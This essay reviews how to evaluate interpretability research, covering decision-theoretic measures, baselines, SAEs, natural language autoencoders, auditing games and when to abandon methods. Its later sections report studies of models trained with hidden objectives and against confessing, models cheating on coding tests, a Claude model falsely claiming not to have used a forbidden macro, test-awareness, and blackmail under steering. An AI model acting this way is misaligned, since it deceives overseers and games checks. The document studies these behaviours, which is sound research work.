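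Other uses call for different measures. When doctors use an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, researchers should check whether the doctors make better or faster decisions, whether they understand the explanation, and whether it stays the same when the case changes slightly. When regulators use a method, researchers should check whether overseeing a model with it costs less than blunt measures such as pausing the model's deployment.

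Only the first criterion, the team's remedy for "grading on a curve", requires comparing a method with other methods. Such a comparison still leaves much unspecified. For example, if a method makes a model refuse more harmful requests than prompting does, but also more harmless ones, whether it is an improvement depends on how bad it is to answer a harmful request compared with refusing a harmless one.

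### Usefulness as a decision problem

Jessica Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that both Orgad's team and the DeepMind team leave the idea of a concrete task too vague. A researcher who reports that an explanation helped people only a little can't say whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for improvement. Hullman proposes that researchers specify five things:

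- the possible states of the world, such as whether a model's training data included toxic comments;
- the actions available, such as flagging the model or not;
- the signal, meaning everything the person sees before deciding;
- the scoring rule, which gives a score to every combination of action and state;
- the information model, meaning how often each signal occurs together with each state.

In Hullman's example, an auditor sees prompts, the model's replies and the most active SAE features with their labels. The auditor scores 1 for correctly deciding whether to flag the model for toxic training data and 0 otherwise. If only 5% of models had such data, an auditor who never flagged anything would average 0.95. An explanation could then add at most 0.05, so a small gain would be weak evidence about its quality. Hullman recommends that researchers calculate this maximum gain before they recruit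 participants.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the general formula. Let *R*(*V*) be the average score of an ideal decision-maker who sees signal *V*, knows all the probabilities and always chooses the best action. Let *R*(∅) be her score if she knows only how common each state is. The value of the signal is

Δ = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅)

They applied this to an invented scoring rule for biopsies and a real collection of medical records and chest X-rays. An ideal user of the records and images would score about 0.12, or roughly 25%, higher than someone who knew only how common the disease was. The task therefore left room for explanations to help doctors.

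The same paper proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker if it can be computed from the input and the model's prediction and she already has both, because she could have worked it out herself. Real people all fall short of this ideal, so explanations can still help them, but experiments have to test whether they do. The results so far are discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, in which providing explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

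The proof doesn't cover every use of interpretability. Suppose an auditor wants to find out which of two models she has, and both give identical answers to every prompt she can think of. Their activations may still differ, and she can't work out those differences from the answers, so even an ideal auditor can learn something new from a method that reads the activations. Marks expects interpretability to have an advantage on this kind of problem.

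Hullman also warns against telling people one scoring rule and judging them by another. If researchers ask auditors to be right as often as possible, then count each missed fault as ten errors, sensible auditors will look incompetent. She recommends asking people for probabilities as well as decisions. If an auditor correctly thinks a fault is 70% likely but doesn't flag the model, the auditor has understood the evidence but failed to act on it. That problem calls for a different remedy than failing to notice the evidence.

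### A method that loses and still helps

An invented example shows what a head-to-head comparison can miss. A developer must decide whether to ship each of 100 models, ten of which have a serious fault. Shipping a sound model gains 1 point, shipping a faulty one loses 10 points, and withholding a model scores 0. If the developer can't tell them apart, shipping all 100 gains 90 points and loses 100, an average of −0.1 per model, so it is better to withhold them all.

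The developer has a standard check that catches 60% of faults and never flags a sound model. It lets four faulty models through, so the developer gains 90 and loses 40, a net gain of 0.5 per model. A new interpretability method also never flags a sound model but catches only 50% of faults, so it is worth 0.4 per model. Because this is less than the standard check's 0.5, the new method gets no credit under a strict baseline requirement.

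The developer can use both, however, and withhold any model that either one flags. The result depends on which faults the two methods miss:

| Checks used | Faulty models shipped | Value per model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard check | 4 | 0.5 |
| New method | 5 | 0.4 |
| Both, if the new method catches only faults the standard check also catches | 4 | 0.5 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 2 | 0.7 |
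| Both, if the new method catches every fault the standard check misses | 0 | 0.9 |

If the two methods' misses are independent, the new method catches half of the four faulty models that the standard check missed. It then adds 0.2 per model, although it is the weaker method. The developer needs to know the gain from seeing both signals instead of the first alone, which is *R*(*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂) − *R*(*V*₁) in the notation of Guo and colleagues. The usual comparison measures *R*(*V*₂) − *R*(*V*₁), which is −0.1 here.

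A method that is worthless alone can still help when added to another. If the new method caught only 8% of faults, a developer with no other check would do better to withhold everything than to rely on it. But if the new method and the standard check missed faults independently, using both would still raise the value from 0.5 to about 0.53.

Assuming that the two methods miss faults independently favors the new method, because some faults are hard for any method to find. A researcher who claims that a new method adds value should therefore run both methods on the same faulty models and count how many the new one catches among those the standard check missed. The sample has to be large. With 100 faulty models, the standard check would miss about 40, and if the new method caught 20 of those, its true rate on such faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

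The extra method gains 0.2 per model, so it is worth running only if it costs less than that. False alarms reduce the gain further, and if the method wrongly flagged more than about 22% of sound models, the developer would do better without it. A fair comparison must also include other possible additions, such as a second prompt written to look for different faults, which might catch the same two models at almost no cost.

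*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods and designing new ones only once baselines have failed. For a developer who needs to catch serious faults, a check that misses 40% of them counts as a failed baseline, even if it beats every rival. Orgad's team describes practical value as "marginal leverage gained over simpler methods", which could mean either doing better than prompting or adding something to it. A method can do the second without the first. But if a user has to pick a single method, as when she only wants customer messages sorted, comparing the methods head to head gives the right answer.

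### What a win leaves open

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives two reasons for using objective tasks, and they resemble Marks's two fears. He argues that such tasks help researchers find insights that are true and, when the tasks are well chosen, insights that matter. The second reason is sound, but the first needs a qualification, because a method can outperform other methods even when its inventors are wrong about why it works.

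How strongly a success supports an explanation depends on how likely the success would have been if the explanation were false. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that SHIFT works by removing the concept of gender in general. She expects it to succeed on the biographies 80% of the time if this is true and 10% if it is false. After a success, she should be about 89% confident in the explanation. Then she learns that removing a few words is enough. A version of SHIFT that did only this might succeed 70% of the time, so the same success should leave her only about 53% confident.

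Strong baselines rule out some of the ways a method can succeed for the wrong reason. They can't rule out reasons that nobody has thought of, and before Hua's test, word deletion was one of these. Researchers who want credit for the explanation as well as the method have to test the explanation directly. They could test SHIFT on biographies that reveal gender without any of the usual words, and check whether switching off an equal number of random features has the same effect.

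A developer who cares only about results still has a reason to want these tests. In the shipping example, testers must know which models are faulty, and the easiest way to ensure this is to train the faults in deliberately. The new method might catch half of them because it detects traces of that extra training. The trial would then show the gain of 0.2 per model, but the method would provide no gain on faults that arose by accident.

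## Claims that fall between the two standards

Some claims must pass both the tests for descriptive findings and the comparison with rival methods that tool claims need. A team that finds an SAE feature for insincere praise has described part of a network. If the team adds that SAEs are good at finding such features, it is making a tool claim. The feature alone can't support that claim, because a method that needs less compute might have found the same thing.

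### Known and unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs do badly at acting on known concepts but well at discovering unknown ones. When researchers test detection or steering, they name a concept beforehand, such as basketball players or the Golden Gate Bridge, and the method has to act on it. In a discovery task, the method has to find the concept that answers a question. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on headlines and learn that surprise does. She already knew what surprise was, so the concept was "unknown" only in that she couldn't have named it as the answer.

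The team offers reasons for the difference. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the activations has an advantage at detection. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so prompting has an advantage at steering. But an SAE gives the researcher a list of candidate concepts to choose from, which neither a probe nor a steering prompt does.

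An SAE feature can also be useful for discovery even when it makes too many errors to be a good detector. A feature that misses half the surprising headlines can still lead a researcher to a true hypothesis about surprise. She can then test the hypothesis without the SAE by labeling the headlines for surprise directly and checking whether the surprising ones get more clicks.

The best evidence for this view comes from a method for generating hypotheses that the same five researchers published earlier in 2025. They train an SAE on numerical representations of texts, select the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe those features in words. They compared this method with topic models, counts of short phrases, prompting a language model, and their own procedure without the SAE. The SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses,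 and human raters found them more helpful.

Their other main example is Anthropic's study of how Claude plans rhymes. The study supports a description of how Claude does this, but it is much weaker evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool, because it didn't test whether another method would have revealed the planning sooner.

Some evidence also counts against the distinction. Kantamneni and colleagues matched two apparent SAE discoveries with simple methods, and Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the flaws in their own datasets without SAEs, given more time. In an online discussion of those results, one person told Marks it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than techniques that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training.

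Peng and Movva's team has softened its position. The original title of the team's paper, as listed in the references of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), ended with "not to act on known concepts". The current version drops those words and mentions newer work in which SAEs do better on known concepts.

### A fair baseline for discovery

Researchers can compare discovery methods fairly if they give each one the same data, budget and number of guesses, and then test every guess on data that none of the methods used. The limit on guesses matters because a method that makes more guesses will get more right by luck.

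The people using each method must also not know the answer beforehand, since it is much easier to find something a second time. The fairest comparison is with whatever they would otherwise have done. For most teams today, that means asking a language model to read a sample of the texts and suggest hypotheses.

*Auditing games* meet most of these conditions. The organisers train a property into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

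They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide its reasons.

Three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, using SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not.

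*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the game but objects that the winners had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". The DeepMind team doubts that searching text by meaning would work on a real hidden goal. Marks accepts that such a search was a good baseline.

A later experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues supports the objection. They replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search those documents.

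### Fifty-six models with something to hide

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and one model is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by using AI investigators and training 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating other people normally. The team trained each behaviour into four models, using either example conversations or documents about the behaviour, followed by weaker or stronger training against confessing.

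The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts per model, for a total of 896 trials per tool.

| What the investigator had | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5 |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3 |
| Chat and varied prompts that fix the start of the reply | 51.6 |
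| Chat and varied prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Chat and varied raw text for the target to continue | 58.0 |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model writes many different prompts, runs them all on the model being studied and returns the answers. None of the three uses the studied model's internals. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, the techniques worked no better than chat alone.

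The tools that use a model's internals helped on some targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target, even though finding a hidden behaviour means searching for an unknown concept. They did help with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one of the four models with this bias, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE and only 1 without, but it succeeded in 15 with one of the prompting tools.

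These results count against the broad claim that SAEs are especially good for discovery, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. The best prompting tools used a second model to produce varied inputs, while the SAE tool used 50 generic prompts. A fairer test would also run the SAE on the varied prompts.

The investigator also contributed to the problem. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri's team calls this the "tool-to-agent gap". Researchers who test a discovery tool should therefore report separately how often its output contained the answer and how often its user found the answer.

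The DeepMind team's objection also applies to the winning tools. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, perhaps because it led them to reproduce their training documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a real misaligned model would most resemble.

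### Putting activations into words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two altered copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation as *ĥ*. The team trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and reports the fraction of variance explained:

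FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from *h* to *ĥ*) / (average squared distance from *h* to the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or even readable. The team kept them readable by first training the verbalizer on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For these summaries, the team asked Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The team admits that this "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

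The paper makes claims of both kinds:

| Claim | Kind | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme before writing the line | Descriptive | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and steering with the difference changed the rhyme |
| An early Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | Descriptive | Explanations mentioned Russian well before the model used it, and the team later found faulty training data |
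| Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects a test without saying so | Descriptive | Explanations mentioned tests more or less often when the team changed how test-like the situation was |
| Explanations become more informative as the NLA trains | Tool, compared only with earlier versions of itself | Scores rose on five evaluations, on one of them only from 83% to 86% |
| NLAs help auditors find hidden motives | Tool | Auditors won more often with an NLA than without one |

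The claim about rhymes has good support. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but the intervention tested the explanation's content. The team says it wasn't trying to outperform other steering methods, so it didn't need to compare its method with them.

The claim about Russian has two parts. Five transcripts, each with a different language, support the descriptive part, because the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The team also found English prompts paired with untranslated replies in the training data, which further supports it. Whether the NLA was the best way to find those data is a separate question, since a search for replies in the wrong language might have found them too.

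Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is in a test, so the team changed things that should affect that belief. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned tests more often on safety and capability tests than in real use, and generally less often when the team rewrote the prompts to seem more realistic. They also mentioned tests less often when the team subtracted a steering vector for being tested. This is the best evidence that the activations contained something about testing and the verbalizer hadn't added it.

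The reported rates of evaluation awareness mean less than they seem to. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for the public, reports that NLAs indicate Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The researchers read NLA explanations of 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. Reading 100 tokens would probably have given a higher figure. They also counted remarks that a problem looked like one from SWE-bench, which is different from suspecting that someone is watching. The paper warns that its figures are useful only for comparisons, and the comparison with real conversations is striking, since the same method flagged less than 1% of them.

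To test the tool claim, the researchers used Marks's model with the hidden motive and trained the NLA on ordinary text without the invented documents. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the model's training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. This partly answers the DeepMind team's objection, because these auditors had no suspicious documents to search.

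An auditor with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. When auditors could search only the data from the model's first training stage, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. The researchers also used earlier work on the same model to choose which layer to read. Output from an NLA at a later layer mentioned many of the model's odd preferences but not the motive that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

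The researchers also changed the rules for judging a win, because the older rules gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable, and they settled on the new rules before judging all the runs, but it favoured the kind of evidence that their method produces. The best prompting tools from AuditBench would be good baselines for the next comparison.

### Explanations the verbalizer may have invented

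NLA explanations often contain false statements. For the rhyme about the rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was thinking, and they warn that the verbalizer might describe structure that is "not actually present".

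*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concludes from this warning that NLAs fail as science and may fail as safety tools. Nobody can trace a sentence in an explanation back to a specific part of the activation, and a monitor that invents suspicious thoughts could mislead the people relying on it. This criticism is right about untested explanations but too sweeping about the rest, because researchers can test individual sentences by changing them and steering the model, as they did with the rabbit.

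The auditing result shows why the two standards have to stay separate. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had already learned about the fictional Oxford study. When it wrote about reward models, the information might have come from the activation or from what it had already learned. An auditor can use the explanation in either case, because it reveals the motive, but it is evidence of what the activation contains only if the information came from there. One could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not trained on the invented documents, and counting how often the verbalizer still mentions the biases of reward models.

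### Changing the label

Researchers can avoid either standard by changing what they call their result. For example, they might gather evidence for a description but promise safer AI in the abstract. They can then call the work basic science when a reviewer asks for a comparison with rival methods, and point to the abstract when a funder asks what the work is for.

A milder version happens when results reach the public. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro (a kind of programming shortcut) in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The paper says NLA explanations "suggest" the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader. Anthropic's public summary presents this hypothesis as a finding, saying the explanations "revealed" Claude thinking about how to avoid detection.

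Researchers can also do the opposite and present a failed tool as a contribution to understanding or discovery. Work on SAEs invites this suspicion. In the discussion with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said people had first hoped SAEs would find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break activations down completely. The team had tested the last two hopes and got poor results. Finding unexpected concepts remained promising, the team member said, but was "a weaker claim alone".

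Marks replied that the probing experiments were a poor test even of the other two hopes, because a perfect SAE might still have lost to an ordinary probe. But he agreed that people who had counted on SAEs for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now think less of them. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations.

Changing a claim after a failure is normal in science and often an improvement, but it becomes an evasion if the new claim goes untested. Peng and Movva's team reports the failures of SAEs in detail and cites a comparison with rival methods on a discovery task, so its narrower claim has its own support. The DeepMind team's study of known and unknown names is less secure. The team values the study mainly as evidence for SAEs as a discovery method, so its own rule calls for a comparison with other methods. The team does have a partial answer,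 because it found the features without using information about whether the model would refuse to answer.

### When the task score takes over

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also raises the opposite worry. It describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen measure, such as how often a model deceives people. It predicts that once both exist, the second will take over, because it is easier to see that a number has moved than to judge what someone has learned about a network.

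*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives some grounds for this worry, since it proposes judging even attempts to fully reverse-engineer networks by their results on tasks. But it also counts a confirmed prediction as a result, and a prediction about a network can test understanding directly.

Auditing games could bring about the takeover without anyone intending it. The DeepMind team describes Marks's game as a test of whether people can understand what is happening inside a model. In AuditBench, the investigators did best by trying many varied prompts, which reveals what a model does but very little about how it does it. If the field ranked research by success in such games, researchers would have good reason to work on better prompts. This would suit a developer who only needs to find hidden behaviour, but people who study how networks produce that behaviour would lose support. With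 NLAs, a reviewer satisfied by the higher win rate would have no reason to ask whether the verbalizer's output came from the activation or from its training.

### Sorting a mixed abstract

Both kinds of mistake are easier to avoid if readers judge an abstract one sentence at a time. For each sentence, they can ask whether it would become false if a simpler method did the same job better. If so, it is a tool claim. If it would remain true even if nobody ever used the result, it is descriptive. A sentence about what future work might achieve is a forecast. An invented abstract contains all three:

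1. "We find an SAE feature in a coding model that is active when the model claims to have run tests that it did not run."
2. "The model uses this feature to decide whether to lie."
3. "Suppressing the feature reduces false claims by 40%."
4. "Our method finds deception that developers would otherwise miss."
5. "These results pave the way for reliable oversight of advanced AI."

In the paper, the feature identifies false claims in 500 new transcripts, and the authors found no such feature in an untrained copy of the model. Suppressing the feature lowers the rate of false claims from 20% to 12%, while suppressing random features leaves the rate at about 20%. The authors did not try any other way of finding or preventing false claims.

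| Sentence | Kind | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptive | Supported by the new transcripts and the null control |
| 2 | Descriptive | Too strong, because the experiment shows that the feature affects false claims but not that the model decides to lie |
| 3 | Descriptive | Supported as the result of an experiment |
| 4 | Tool | Unsupported, because the authors did not test what developers would find by other means |
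| 5 | Forecast | Unsupported by anything in the paper |

The third sentence shows why the exact wording matters. It reports the effect of changing the network, so it needs only the comparison with random features. If it had said that suppressing the feature is a good way to prevent false claims, it would have needed a comparison with instructing the model to list only the tests it had run.

The authors don't need to run every missing experiment before they publish. They can replace the second sentence with "The feature affects how often the model makes such claims", and the fourth with "We have not tested whether other methods would have found this behaviour". They can turn the fifth into a plan to repeat the search on models whose hidden faults the investigators don't know. The abstract will sound less exciting, but a reviewer will have no reason to demand a comparison with a rival method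 for the first sentence, or to accept the fourth because the first is well supported.

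## How long a method may go without beating baselines, and who decides

A team can honestly write that it has not compared its method with others. If it still writes this after five years of work on the method, readers will suspect that it expects the method to do worse. At some point the team, its employer or its funders have to decide whether to continue. A strict baseline requirement gives them a simple rule, which is to stop work on any method that fails to beat the baselines.

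People who follow this rule may stop a method that would eventually have succeeded, or continue one that never will. How early they should apply the rule depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### Two kinds of error

In an invented example, researchers are developing 100 young interpretability methods. Ten of these would eventually pay off, though nobody knows which. The researchers test every method against its rivals. They haven't yet learned to use the methods well, so only 20% of the ten good ones pass, along with 5% of the other ninety. On average, the results look like this:

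| | Would pay off | Would not pay off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Fail | 8 | 85.5 | 93.5 |

If the researchers stop every method that fails, they save the cost of continuing 93.5 projects and lose 8 successes. This is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about 11.7 times the cost of continuing one project (93.5 ÷ 8).

Failing such an early test is weak evidence against a method, since it lowers the method's chance of success only from 10% to 8.6%. Passing raises that chance to 31%. Early tests are therefore much better for choosing which methods to expand than which to stop.

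Now suppose the methods have matured, and 80% of the good ones pass. Stopping those that fail saves 87.5 projects and loses only 2 successes, so the rule is a net benefit unless a success is worth more than about 44 projects. A method that fails at this stage has a 2.3% chance of eventually succeeding.

More generally, let *p* be the share of methods that would pay off, *s* the share of good methods that pass, and *f* the share of the others that pass. The rule pays if a success is worth less than *T* projects, where

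*T* = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *s*))

### Why the rule should tighten with age

The main reason to be stricter with older methods is that *s* should rise as people learn to use a method. SAE features, for example, steered better once Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled and tuned them. If a method still loses to baselines after several groups have tried to improve it, poor use becomes a less likely explanation.

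Failures also add up. If the early tests in the example were independent, a method that failed five of them would have a 4.5% chance of proving useful, and *T* would rise to about 22. Nine early failures would count as much against a method as one failure on the mature test. Real failures are rarely independent, though. Three of the main negative results on SAEs came from teams that used Gemma Scope, so a fault in those SAEs could have affected all three.

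A third reason is that the researchers could work on something else. Suppose they can always start a new method with the usual 10% chance of paying off. A young method that has failed once is still the better choice if finishing it would take at least 15% less work than starting afresh. For a mature method that has failed, finishing would have to take at least 77% less work. Some mature methods might still be the better choice, because much of the work on them is already done.

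The time a method is allowed before it must beat baselines should be measured by how much effort people have put into it, not by how many years have passed. Two students who have worked on a technique now and then since 2020 may have put less effort into it than several large teams put into SAEs in the first eighteen months.

### What nobody has measured

The threshold depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows:

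| Share of methods that would pay off | *T* if 20% of good methods pass | *T* if 80% of good methods pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59 | 234 |
| 10% | 11.7 | 44 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 12 |

Someone who thinks 30% of young methods would pay off should stop very few of them for failing an early test. Someone who thinks 2% would pay off should stop nearly all that fail, unless a success would be enormously valuable. These two people could agree about every published experiment and still disagree about the rule. The share of bad methods that pass the test has much less effect on which failing methods to stop. In the first example, raising that share from 0 to 20% lowers *T* only from about 12 to 10.

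Researchers can't easily learn these numbers from experience, because once they stop a method they never find out whether it would have worked. They could continue a random sample of the methods that fail and record what happens. But if they continued one in ten of the 93.5 failures, they should expect less than one success, so they would need many rounds to learn much.

People also disagree about how valuable success would be. In the discussion of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argued that a thorough understanding of networks could be far more useful than today's practical methods. Training a model against an interpretability signal rewards it for hiding what the signal detects, and the commenter thought deeper understanding might be harder to evade. On this view, an approach should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work,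 perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

If AI agents cut the resources a project needs to a tenth, a success that used to be worth five projects would be worth fifty, which is above both thresholds in the main example. Researchers could then justify continuing many more methods that had failed. But the same agents could also run baselines with little effort, so researchers would have less excuse for not knowing how their methods compare.

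### Lakatos and the patience of science

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists should treat a young research programme leniently, since it can take decades to produce good results. By a research programme he meant a series of theories with a common core, which supporters protect by changing less central assumptions when experiments contradict the theories. He called a programme progressive if it predicted new facts and experiments confirmed some of them, and degenerating if its supporters only adjusted it to fit facts that others had found.

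One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists kept measuring chlorine at about 35.5, however carefully they purified it. In the twentieth century, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemical purification could not separate. The chemists had measured correctly, but Prout's idea failed a reasonable test for about a century because nobody had the means to test it properly.

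Lakatos was lenient towards struggling programmes only if their supporters admitted the poor record, and he thought journals could refuse their papers and foundations could refuse them money. Paul Feyerabend objected that this gave no guidance on when to stop, because a degenerating programme can always recover, so if it is reasonable to wait, it may be reasonable to wait a little longer. The filter model offers a partial reply, since each further failure lowers the chance of success and people can decide beforehand how low a chance they will accept.

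Lakatos's criterion is closer to the standard for descriptive findings than to a strict baseline requirement, because it rewards predictions that come true. SAEs have a mixed record by this criterion. The DeepMind team's prediction that SAE probes would perform better on unfamiliar data mostly failed, but predictions about the features for known and unknown names came true.

### Industrial policy for a young method

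Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested exempting promising methods from baseline requirements until a final comparison. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written debate with Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, he said he was fine with substantial "industrial policy" for mechanistic interpretability, meaning subsidies for work that seems promising but isn't competitive yet. He added that "we do actually care about the final comparison".

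Governments have long protected young industries from foreign competition for reasons similar to those for giving a new method time to beat baselines. Economists usually add that the industry must eventually survive without protection, and that its later gains must repay the cost. Protected firms often campaign to keep their protection, and researchers who have built careers on a method have a similar motive to ask for more time.

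Greenblatt didn't say when the final comparison should take place. Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood, proposed that until then a line of research should have either some contact with evidence, most easily through a task on which it improves over time, or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful. This condition is much milder than a strict baseline requirement, because a method can improve for years and still do worse than prompting.

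The participants disagreed about how to measure progress within interpretability. One option was a substitution test like those Gao later recommended, which measures how much of a model's performance survives when an explanation replaces part of it. Shlegeris objected that on this kind of scale GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019, is already most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score highly without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce the model to the level of GPT-3.5, though he said he should check his numbers. Nanda was not convinced that explanations needed to reach anything like 99%, and said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if they did.

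If Shlegeris and Greenblatt are right, a subsidised field could raise its score from 50% to 90% and still explain little that its funders care about. Measuring performance on an outside task avoids this problem, although the task may be a poor proxy in other ways.

Nanda also suggested that some of the mess inside models might come from superposition, and that really good SAEs might clear it up. Shlegeris called this position coherent, but said its supporters had to argue for it because it did not follow from their results so far. SAEs thus received something like the exemption Greenblatt described, based on an argument about what they might become. The comparisons came about fifteen months later, although nobody had set a date for them.

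### Two weeks, or a month or two

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's own team at DeepMind recommends a much shorter limit for exploratory projects. Researchers should follow their curiosity for a fixed period (the team aims for "an aggressive two weeks"), stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether they are stuck. At the end, they should look for a proxy task that could confirm their findings, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they have no task and want to continue, they should extend only once, again with a time limit.

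This is less strict than it sounds. Researchers may choose the task after making their discovery, and a confirmed prediction is enough unless they are proposing a method. The team also lets them try a new approach to the same problem every two weeks, and accepts longer periods for slow work, such as designing new architectures. In its reply to objections, the team says the limit can be a point at which researchers consciously decide whether to continue. Team members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs.

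The team also recommends a compromise, especially for less experienced researchers, in which they choose a provisional task, work on it for a few days, and change it if it turns out to be a bad one. The team did this when it searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour and for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. It found both, and felt that the work had been much less productive before the team had a goal.

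Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic works with fewer limits. It starts from an interesting question or behaviour and tries many techniques until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before then. His team took a month or two to find the main result of its project on the Assistant character, so a two-week limit with one extension of the same length might have ended the project too early.

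The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates another reason to save the task for the end. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and they found that it blackmailed people more often. The blackmail rate was informative because they had not chosen the vector to increase it. If they had searched for the vector that raised the rate most, they might have found one that simply made Claude more malicious.

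Two weeks and several decades can both be reasonable limits, because the first applies to one researcher's approach and the second to a whole field's research programme. A researcher who drops an approach after two weeks loses little and can come back to it later. If a field drops a programme, people stop training students in it and maintaining its tools, which makes it much harder to revive. It makes sense, then, for a field to wait much longer than a researcher before giving up.

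### What reviewers ask for

The dispute would matter less if no conference or journal enforced a strict baseline requirement. The 2026 reviewing guidelines for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, don't impose one. Reviewers assess whether the evidence supports a paper's claims. To judge significance, they consider whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, but also whether it advances understanding or draws new conclusions from existing data. The guidelines don't require a paper to introduce a new method.

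The conference now asks authors in its main track to choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers apply the same criteria differently to each:

| Type | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| General | Sound work with well-supported claims |
| Theory | Correct proofs, with no need for experiments or for better results than existing methods |
| Use-Inspired | A real need outside the conference, and comparison of any new method with standard ones, including those that don't use machine learning |
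| Concept & Feasibility | A highly original idea, strongly supported but too broad to validate fully in one paper |
| Negative Results | A surprising failure that changes how people think about an important question, with an analysis of it |

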